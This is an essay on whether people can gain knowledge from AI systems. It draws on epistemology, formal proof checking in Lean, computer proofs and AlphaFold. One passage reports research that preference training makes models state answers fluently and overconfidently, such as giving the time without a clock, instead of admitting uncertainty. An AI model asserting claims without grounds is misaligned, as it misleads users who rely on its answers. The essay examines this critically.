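Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models reliably transmit information whose basis other people have already established, but argues that the models lack reflective justification. Internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, as reasons are, while externalists hold that it need not be accessible and can be, for instance, the reliability of the process that produced the belief. Hila argues that only internalist justification produces knowledge, and worries that people who accept reliable answers without asking for reasons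 will gradually lose the habit of asking.

Taken strictly, that standard would disqualify most of what people learn at school, where pupils take facts such as the mass of an electron on trust. Hila allows some trust of this kind, but people who have no reasons of their own for a claim must at least keep evaluating whether the source is reliable. A pupil who does that with a textbook can also do it with a chatbot, given some evidence about the chatbot's reliability.

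### Inference from what is not known

The bucket-brigade picture has a counterpart in one person's reasoning, which epistemologists call counter-closure. This is the principle that someone who believes *q* solely because they competently inferred it from *p* knows *q* only if they know *p*. Ordinary closure works in the opposite direction, from knowledge of the premises to knowledge of the conclusions people deduce from them.

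Ted Warfield used ordinary cases in 2005 to challenge the idea that we can know a conclusion by inference only if we know the premises. In one, a man has a meeting at 7 p.m. His reliable watch reads 2:58, and he reasons that it is exactly 2:58, so he isn't late. It is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he cannot know it, but it would be odd to say he doesn't know that he isn't late.

Defenders of counter-closure answer that the man's knowledge rests on a vaguer premise that he also accepts and does know, that it is about 2:58. Critics find this suspicious because, had the watch been exactly right, everyone would have said that he reasoned from the exact time, and the watch's being a minute fast does not change which premise he used. They still have to explain why false premises usually do ruin an inference. If an onlooker sees Nogot driving a Ford, wrongly assumes it is his, and concludes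 that someone in the class owns a Ford, the conclusion may be true because a different classmate, Havit, owns one. Nobody would call that knowledge. The usual explanation is that the watch-owner's evidence still supports his conclusion after the mistake is discovered, whereas the onlooker's does not.

Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines these principles because they allegedly limit what AI can do for its users. An AI system might transmit knowledge or understanding it possesses, or it might possess neither and still generate them in a human being. Counter-closure appears to threaten the second possibility. If an inference can't produce knowledge without starting from knowledge, it is hard to see how a machine that has none could produce it in a person.

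The threat is weaker than it looks, because counter-closure concerns the premises in the pupil's head and makes no demand on the chatbot. A cautious pupil might reason like this:

1. The chatbot states that Earth's axis is tilted.
2. What this chatbot states about school astronomy is almost always true.
3. So Earth's axis is tilted.

Counter-closure requires the pupil to know the first two lines. The pupil can read the first on the screen, and can know the second if somebody has kept a record. A pupil with only a hunch that chatbots are usually right rightly fails this test. To rule out the cautious pupil as well, a critic needs a version of the principle that applies between parties, so that nobody can know something through a source that does not know it. This is the same principle about testimony that Stella's case already counts against.

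### Reading a model as an instrument

The cautious pupil treats the chatbot more like a thermometer than a teacher, and people don't ask whether a thermometer knows the temperature. If a model is an instrument, the principle about speakers does not apply to it, and the question is what entitles people to rely on instruments whose workings they can't inspect.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's answer for computer simulations, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), is computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The person need not know how the simulation works. Durán and Formanek accept that some simulations are essentially opaque, in Humphreys's sense that no human could know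 all the relevant steps, but argue that scientists can still have good grounds for trusting them.

Those grounds come from four sources. The first is verification and validation. Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing the results with observations. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether simulations built on different assumptions agree. The third is the method's history of successes and failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts who know the subject and can recognise an absurd result.

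Durán later applied the approach to medical AI with Karin Jongsma, but some parts of it suit chatbots better than others. Verification is barely possible, because there is no written rule about the seasons for the program to carry out correctly. The approach therefore relies almost entirely on validation, which means comparing answers with what people already know. This is easy for stabilised knowledge, since the correct answers are in print. Robustness is harder to judge. Chatbots from three companies may have learned from many of the same texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements. A history of success is useful only while the model stays the same.

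Even a thermometer needs more than a good record to give someone knowledge. Duncan Pritchard imagines a man called Temp whose broken thermometer fluctuates at random, while a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the reading does not respond to the room. A chatbot has never measured Earth's axis. If its answers respond to the facts, they do so through people who measured the axis and wrote down what they found. So even if we treat a model as an instrument, it still depends on people who have knowledge.

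*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on modelling AIs as testifiers, takes a position between treating an AI as an instrument and treating it as a speaker. It uses the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. Physicists once modelled gas molecules as billiard balls, using their motion and collisions but ignoring their colour. Similarly, a person can use the parts of human testimony that help in reasoning about an AI and ignore the rest. For example, Fricker asks listeners to judge a speaker's competence and sincerity. Competence carries over well to AI, and although a model has no sincerity to judge, a user can ask whether its developer trained it to be right or to please.

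Computational reliabilism is incomplete as a guide to action. If reliability alone justifies a belief, a pupil who trusts a reliable chatbot for no reason, or because of its friendly logo, is justified. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that if the theory is to guide action, people need internal justification, which depends on the information each of them has. They add that this typically requires an institutionalised division of labour. Few pupils could test a chatbot properly, and few patients could test a scanner, but they can have a reason to think that someone competent has done so.

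### The doctor who is lucky to be right

Philosophers have argued against relying on an opaque system's track record in medicine. Holm (2023) contrasts two views on when a doctor may use such a system's output. The Validation View requires only that the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. The Explanation View, which Holm defends, also requires that the doctor have access to an explanation of why the system produced that output.

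*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* (Schmidt, Putora and Fijten, 2025) goes further and argues that the doctor does not even know that the system's correct predictions are true. Its argument builds on the safety account of knowledge. *Safety and Future Dependence* (Zhao, 2025) states this account as the view that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false.

A lottery shows how safety differs from probability. Someone holds one of a million tickets and, before hearing the result, believes it has lost because the odds of winning are so low. The belief is almost certainly true, but most people would say the holder doesn't know it yet. The holder does know after reading the winning number in a newspaper, although newspapers surely misprint numbers more often than once in a million times. Defenders of safety explain that the ticket could easily have won, since only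 a few balls needed to fall differently, whereas a careful newspaper would not easily have printed the wrong number. On this account, a high percentage of correct answers doesn't guarantee knowledge, which depends on whether the answer could easily have been wrong.

In the medical case, an opaque AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable and forms a true belief based on its output. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the doctor is still lucky, because AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot see what this one is doing or check whether its output is correct, and the stakes are high. They conclude that the doctor's belief is not knowledge, since knowledge is incompatible with luck.

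According to Safety*, the condition that Schmidt and colleagues defend, a person knows that *p* only if, roughly, the belief that *p* could not easily be false relative to that person's perspective. A doctor's belief therefore does not satisfy Safety* merely because a well-built system could not easily have been wrong. Even if the system is working perfectly, from the doctor's perspective this could easily be one of the occasions when it isn't, and general evidence of reliability does not remove that possibility.

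The condition is hard to restrict to AI. Doctors rely every day on laboratory results they didn't produce and can't recheck at the bedside. Laboratories sometimes mix up samples, and the stakes can be just as high. If a doctor lacks knowledge whenever a hidden fault is possible, doctors know far less than people think, with or without AI. The best reply is that laboratories have controls that usually catch such faults, and the doctor knows about them. This distinguishes laboratories from AI systems that lack such controls, but monitoring could supply them without making the systems transparent. The appeal to stakes is also disputable, because many philosophers think the stakes affect whether to act on a belief, not whether it is knowledge. Safety itself has critics, including Zhao, who argues that either some knowledge is unsafe or the safety account has an implausible consequence.

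Even if Schmidt and colleagues are right about the doctor, the pupil is better placed. The chatbot is opaque and may malfunction, but a pupil who is wrong about the seasons only loses a mark, and can check the Earth's tilt in any astronomy book. The doctor cannot look up how one patient's cancer will progress. Two of the features that make the doctor lucky, the high stakes and the lack of a way to check the answer, are therefore missing from the classroom when a lesson keeps to stabilised knowledge and somebody can consult a book.

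### Whether someone has to vouch for the claim

Comparing a model to an instrument will not satisfy those who think being told something differs in kind from reading a dial. The assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defended in 2005, holds that a speaker who tells someone that *p* offers a guarantee. Moran contrasts this with a photograph, which would be the same evidence if it had fallen out of someone's pocket. A person who tells a friend something takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the friend a reason to believe it. The friend has a right to complain if the claim turns out false, and can refer anyone who challenges it to the speaker.

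A model can do this only if it can bear responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady's argument against AI teachers is similar, and it also does not rule out that a model's output can be good evidence, as the photograph is.

Lackey has a well-known objection to the assurance view. Suppose a woman tells a colleague a piece of news, and someone on the other side of a thin wall overhears. She has offered no guarantee to the eavesdropper, who has no right to complain if she is wrong. Yet the eavesdropper seems to gain the same knowledge as the colleague. If so, the guarantee matters for how people should treat one another and for whom to blame, but it doesn't decide who gains knowledge. A pupil reading a chatbot's answer would, like the eavesdropper, have no guarantee but might still gain knowledge.

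Someone in the system may still need to take responsibility. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their work, and that nobody can take responsibility for how an AI application works when its relevant internal details are unknown. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) agrees that trust is needed but rejects the rest of the argument, saying that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. Anyone who takes responsibility for the work of a colleague or a model needs evidence about its quality and the power to stop relying on it.

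*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) considers two theories of when a listener is justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, while anti-reductionists require only that nothing suggests the speaker is unreliable. Both would let a listener believe an always truthful friend who says the main road is closed, but only anti-reductionists would let the listener believe an unfamiliar neighbour who says the same. DuVall concludes that on either theory, or a hybrid of the two, a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary speaker. People should therefore not trust a model as they would a neighbour without first having the kind of evidence they would want about a specialist.

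*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a reason for that caution, arguing that training on human preferences produces models that imitate confidence "without access to epistemic justification". Raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training favours a fluent assertion over "I don't know". In one exchange from October 2024, a commercial model gave the exact time in Tokyo and stated only when challenged that it had no access to a clock. DeVilling also notes that a model can be well calibrated internally and still mislead. Suppose it assigns 70 per cent confidence to 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it presents all 50 without qualification, the user can't tell them from answers with much higher confidence.

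The claim about access is strong for the clock but weak for the tilt. A model without a clock has no way to work out the time in Tokyo. Many chatbots now have a clock and can search the web, so that example no longer applies to them, but they still tend to be overconfident. A model can give the grounds for its claim about the tilt when asked. Those grounds support the claim even if they played no part in producing the model's first answer, just as the evidence in Stella's library books supports the claim she does not believe.

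### A thousand questions

Suppose a chatbot is right 99 times in 100, and a pupil asks it 1,000 questions and believes every answer. The pupil ends up with about 990 true beliefs and 10 false ones. The theories disagree about how many of the true beliefs are knowledge.

| Theory | What it implies about the 990 true beliefs |
|---|---|
| The speaker must know | None is knowledge by testimony, if models know nothing |
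| Someone further back must know (Fricker) | Those that trace back to people who knew can be knowledge |
| The statement must be reliable (Lackey) | All can be, if 99 per cent is reliable enough and the pupil has reason to trust the chatbot |
| Computational reliabilism | All are justified, and so are the 10 false ones |
| Ordinary safety | Only those the chatbot could not easily have got wrong |
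| Safety* | Only those that could not easily be false from the pupil's perspective, which may be very few |
| Assurance | None is knowledge by testimony unless a person vouches for it, though the output may be good evidence |

For most of these theories, whether the pupil knows depends on where the errors fall as well as on the total of 990 true beliefs. One possibility is that the errors are scattered, so that every answer, including the one about the tilt, has the same 1 per cent chance of being wrong through an unlucky draw of words. Each true belief is then like the belief that a lottery ticket has lost. It is very probably true, but a different draw could have made it false, so a strict defender of safety might deny that the pupil knows any of the 990.

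The errors could instead cluster. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions are about textbook material and 50 are about obscure topics, such as the dates of minor astronomers, and the chatbot makes 1 mistake in the first group and 9 in the second. It is still right 990 times, but its accuracy is about 99.9 per cent on the textbook questions and 82 per cent on the obscure ones. The 949 true textbook beliefs are now far safer than before, because the chatbot would have given the same answers on almost any attempt. The 41 true beliefs about obscure topics are less safe than before. Nearly one in five answers on those topics is wrong, and the wording may not reveal which.

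Clustering also raises an old problem for reliabilism, the generality problem. The process that produces an answer about a minor astronomer is 99 per cent reliable if it is described as "this chatbot answering questions", and 82 per cent reliable if it is described as "this chatbot answering questions about obscure topics". Both descriptions are correct, and reliabilists need a reason to prefer one. The narrower description is the better guide for a pupil deciding what to believe, if the pupil can tell an obscure topic from a familiar one. A pupil who can't will trust the answer about the astronomer as much as an answer about the seasons, a topic on which the chatbot is more reliable.

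This pattern favours using models for stabilised knowledge, where many texts agree and the answers are easy to validate. It does not cover every error. A model trained on medical textbooks from before the 1990s would have consistently blamed stomach ulcers, a central topic, on acid and stress. Repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake, because neither the textbook writers nor their sources yet knew the real cause.

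A school that wants to rely on a record of the chatbot's accuracy therefore has to sort the results by topic. If it tests 300 of the pupil's questions at random, it should expect about 3 errors and may report that the chatbot is 99 per cent accurate. That overall figure would not show that nearly all the errors come from the 15 or so questions on obscure topics.

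## Checking an answer without knowing how it was found

A record of a chatbot's accuracy helps people who have to take its answers on trust. The reply to the objection is strongest for people who can test an answer directly, because the test would catch a wrong answer from any source, whether or not anyone can trace how the source reached it.

### The gap between finding and checking

Suppose a teacher asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8051. A pupil who divides 8051 by each prime number in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3 leaves 8051. This proves that the answer is right even if the pupil copied it from a chatbot.

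RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that a security company published as a challenge to codebreakers. According to PostQuantum.com, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it in September 2026 with the help of the company's model, Claude, which adapted existing software to run on idle machines. Anyone can check the result by multiplying two numbers of about 135 digits each, without knowing why Claude wrote the code as it did. A laptop can do this in far less than a second, and a person could do it on paper with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications.

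Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the cryptographers' word "certificate" for a short object that makes a claim easy to check. The two factors of RSA-896 are a certificate for the claim that it is not prime. A counterexample can also be a certificate. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that at least five fifth powers must be added to make another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, which disproves the conjecture regardless of how the search was done.

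The gap between finding an answer and checking it is wider for some claims than for others. To confirm by division that 8053 is prime, a pupil has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is as much work as discovering it in the first place. Mathematicians know cleverer ways to certify that a number is prime, but a reader needs some theory to use them. Checking a claim about infinitely many cases, such as every triangle or every even number, requires a proof.

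### When a network only supplies the idea

The philosopher Eamon Duede applies a similar thought to science. Many philosophers doubted that opaque neural networks could give scientists justified results, while scientists were reporting breakthroughs made with them. Duede argues that this happened because the philosophers weren't looking at how scientists use the networks. Researchers often use a network in what Reichenbach called the context of discovery. It suggests where to look, and they then justify what they find by other means, so its opacity does no harm.

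One of Duede's cases comes from knot theory. In 2021 a team of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers reported training a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did far better than chance, which suggested a previously unknown connection between the two. The team examined which measurements affected the predictions most, guessed a formula, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved a theorem. A reader can check the proof without trusting the network.

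This defence of opaque networks does not cover cases where the output is the only evidence. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a scientific claim in need of justification, or base a high-stakes decision on it. The doctor with an opaque prediction about one patient's cancer faces this problem.

Pupils use chatbots both for discovery and as sources to rely on. A pupil who can't see why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees might get a hint from a chatbot to draw a line through the top corner parallel to the base. If the pupil then completes the proof, they have used the chatbot for discovery. A pupil who copies the date of a treaty from a chatbot into an essay has no evidence for the date except the chatbot's output.

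### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Mathematicians have gone furthest in separating finding an answer from checking it. They use programs called proof assistants, most often Lean, to verify formal proofs. Checking the simple fact that two even numbers add up to an even number takes three steps.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language: for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* is even and *b* is even, then *a* + *b* is even. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, supplies the definition of "even", which is that *a* = *m* + *m* for some number *m*.
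2. Someone writes a proof. If *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*, then *a* + *b* = (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*). Lean's software fills in the small steps that people skip, such as the rules for reordering a sum, and produces a complete formal object called a proof term.
3. A small program called the kernel goes through the proof term and tests whether every step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. A single bad step makes it reject the whole proof.

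The kernel's verdict does not depend on whether a person, a conventional program or an opaque model wrote the proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the software building proof terms is untrusted by design, because the kernel has to reject bad terms without help.

Until recently, people had to do most of that writing. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that formalising the proof took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof filled 13 million lines and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Checking it was easier than finding it, but still took a powerful computer.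 In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the British mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number *s* with real part greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

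ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and Lean code but no paper setting out the argument. The code ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Mathematicians therefore had to accept or reject the proof without reading it or following how Claude had found it.

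*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in about a day. They established that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the code proves this statement rather than a similar one, and that the kernel and several other checking programs accept the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Comparisons with two separate tools showed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was identical to Mathlib's version.

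Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before Claude's proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Claude's argument. In ordinary language, the statement is that for every complex number *s* other than 1, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½. A mathematics student can compare this with the statement in a textbook.

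Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the kernel accepted every file, and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel called nanoda, which Chris Bailey developed separately, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but nobody has to trust Claude Code's report of the outcome, because the kernels are ordinary programs, Rubinstein published the scripts, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, did their own checks.

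On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that the statements had not changed and that six kernels accepted the new proof after a five-hour run.

### What people still have to trust

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in The Lean Language Reference, lists the assumptions that remain even after the most careful check. The main ones concern the checking programs, the axioms and logic, and the meaning of the statement.

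Checking programs can have bugs. In July 2026 both Lean's official kernel and an outdated version of nanoda accepted a false proof, and Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), saying he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes something close to such a case. A search with an OpenAI system found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Catching faults that people had gone looking for is less impressive than catching one in a proof that somebody believed, but the result suggests that separately written checkers tend to have different bugs.

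Lean's developers have since added a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is correct. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura explains that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The proof doesn't cover faults in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Claude wrote con-leche under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, and the official kernel checked the proof of its correctness. Models from one company therefore helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that tested it. The test doesn't depend on that program, because nanoda and the official kernel gave the same result. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection and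 says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

Axioms are the assumptions from which every proof starts, and Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements that imply each other count as equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and objects that a mathematician declares equivalent become equal in a new collection built for the purpose. A gap in a proof shows up as an additional axiom, so a reader can detect it by having Lean list the axioms the proof uses. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that nobody can prove the axioms of systems of this kind free of contradiction without relying on assumptions at least as doubtful. Ordinary mathematics has the same limitation. Hales cites a result that theories like Lean's and standard set theory can each be translated into the other, if the set theory includes some extra assumptions about very large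 infinite sets.

It is harder to guarantee that the formal statement matches the intended one, because no kernel checks this. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because it can have a valid proof. For example, a theorem that applies only to numbers both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true but worthless, because no such numbers exist.

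Some mismatches are easy to see. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For other theorems, just reading the statement takes a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is easy to check by comparison, because it is one sentence long and experts had already examined the definitions it uses.

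A formal proof can also fail to match the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the written proof. An AI translating a flawed argument into Lean can silently replace it with a sound one, and Lean will accept the result. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. Bastounis and colleagues object to using Lean code to certify the prose. Their objection does not undermine a theorem whose formal statement people have read and understood, and it hardly applies to the Riemann proof, which Alpöge released as code.

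### A proof that specialists can read

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem and that a person can check in the traditional way. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay still and the plane of the equator turns but remains the same plane, so the axis and the plane are invariant subspaces of the rotation. In a complex space with two or more dimensions, but finitely many, every linear transformation has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the same is true in ℓ², the infinite-dimensional space of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The question covers transformations that stretch lists by no more than some fixed factor, and subspaces that contain all their limit points.

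The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the paper is only five pages long. Claude built the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that assuming it has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. This is a counterexample, like the sum of four fifth powers, but readers have to follow the argument to check it because they can't confirm it by addition.

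Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument before publication, and the company also released a Lean version. The auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean code, ran it through three kernels and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Lean version differs slightly from the paper. Its transformation is a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. A specialist can therefore check the result by reading the paper, by examining the formal statement and running the code, or by doing both.

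Reading proofs has worked well on this problem before. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer. A gap was found within days, and they withdrew the paper when they could not close it. Readers of the Riemann proof have less to work with. Rubinstein's guide to it is a 265-page draft written with the help of three companies' AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and fully proves none of them. The Lean code proves what is needed, but that doesn't show whether anyone understands such a proof.

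### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers had argued about unreadable proofs half a century earlier. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map needing five colours. Checking the arrangements took the computer more than a thousand hours, and no person could repeat the whole calculation by hand.

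The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians who accepted Appel and Haken's argument for the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that the conclusion follows. Appel and Haken's argument had a gap that only a report of a successful computer run could fill. Belief in that report rests on evidence from engineering and physics about how well the machine and its program work. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical, so that people now knew a theorem in something like the way they know the result of an experiment. He did not say that the theorem was false or that people should reject it.

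Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon proves many theorems that others can check, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone to follow. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable. A pupil who cites a chatbot is doing much the same as the Martians.

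The American philosopher Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by distinguishing what makes a belief possible from what justifies it. Someone working through a long proof on paper has to see the symbols and remember the earlier lines, but we don't count eyesight and memory as evidence for the theorem. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what appears to be an intelligible message from a rational source unless there is reason for doubt, and that this entitlement does not come from experience. On this view, reading a computer's output can work like reading one's own notes, and the resulting knowledge can be as independent of experience as knowledge gained by following a proof oneself.

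Burge's argument assumes that the computer's output derives from reason, for example through the people who designed the program. This is plausible for Lean's kernel and for Appel and Haken's program, which they wrote to carry out a mathematical argument. It is less plausible for a chatbot's unsupported assertion, and anyone who has heard that chatbots invent book titles has a reason for doubt that cancels the entitlement. Tymoczko and Burge agree that a computer proof can provide knowledge but disagree about what kind.

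People can also be wrong about proofs they can read. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Computers once supplied only part of the theorem's proof, but they can now check all of it. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, in a proof assistant then called Coq. With that proof, people could trust a small kernel that had been tested on many other problems instead of a program written for this one.

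### Proteins that nobody has measured

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, on which much of its function depends. This structure can't be established by proof, and measuring it with X-rays or an electron microscope is slow and expensive. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the structure from the order of the amino acids. It is opaque in a similar way to a language model, though it isn't one. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that scientists know of no general principle that explains how proteins fold, and that if AlphaFold has learned one, nobody can extract it from the network.

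Researchers can still compare the predictions with measurements. In a regular competition called CASP, teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can copy the answers. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 indicates that the predicted position is probably accurate. Scores below 50 often occur in stretches with no fixed shape.

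The scores come from the same network as the predictions, so they are not an independent check. They are still informative, because higher scores generally went with smaller errors when researchers compared the predictions with measured structures. A chatbot that presents every answer with equal confidence gives users no comparable indication of how accurate each answer is likely to be.

Laboratories had measured about 170,000 protein structures by 2020. AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024, and nobody will ever measure most of them. For a protein that has not been measured, scientists know the order of the amino acids, the predicted shape, the confidence score and how often similar predictions have turned out right. This is good evidence that the shape is roughly as predicted, provided the protein resembles the ones in the tests. It may not, because some proteins are much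 easier to measure than others, so the measured ones are not a random sample.

It is disputed whether a high rate of correct predictions is enough for scientific knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares relying on such a rate to believing from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost. It contrasts this with scientists' knowledge that Halley's comet will return in 2061, which is based on a theory that predicts the return. Yet it concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, since science as a whole can know things that no scientist has in mind, perhaps including a principle of folding hidden in the network. That conclusion depends on the network containing such a principle, which is hard to confirm while nobody can read the network. It is safer to claim that scientists know the predicted shape is probably close to the real one.

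In a separate paper, Duede argues that the reasons for trusting deep learning differ from those for trusting instruments or experts. People build thermometers using a known theory of heat, and an expert can give reasons. AlphaFold's users have neither, so their trust has to rest mostly on tests against measured structures. How much they need to rely on those tests depends on what they do with the prediction. In drug research, scientists use a predicted shape as a guide for designing molecules, then test the molecules in a laboratory. A drug that passes its trials works even if the predicted shape was wrong. A biologist who copies the shape into a database as a fact has no such second test.

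### School subjects from arithmetic to literature

Claims taught in school also differ in how directly a pupil can check the grounds for them. The table lists them from the most direct check to the least.

| Claim | Most direct check | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 6 solves 2*x* + 7 = 19 | Put 6 into the equation | Arithmetic |
| The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees | Follow a proof | The axioms of plane geometry |
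| Zinc releases hydrogen from dilute hydrochloric acid | Try it in a laboratory | Pure materials and a test for hydrogen |
| A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron | Look it up | Other people's measurements |
| The Battle of Hastings took place on 14 October 1066 | Compare early written accounts | The survival and honesty of the accounts |
| Hamlet delays his revenge because he doubts the ghost | Reread the play | The reader's judgement |

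Claims within a subject can differ as much as claims from different subjects. In chemistry, a pupil can check on paper that an equation balances. Suppose a chatbot offers this one for copper in hydrochloric acid:

Cu + 2HCl → CuCl₂ + H₂

Each side has one copper atom, two hydrogen atoms and two chlorine atoms, so the equation balances. But copper does not release hydrogen from dilute hydrochloric acid. A pupil who drops a strip of copper into the acid will see no bubbles, whereas zinc fizzes. Counting atoms therefore can't show whether the reaction happens, and checking that takes an experiment or a reference work based on experiments.

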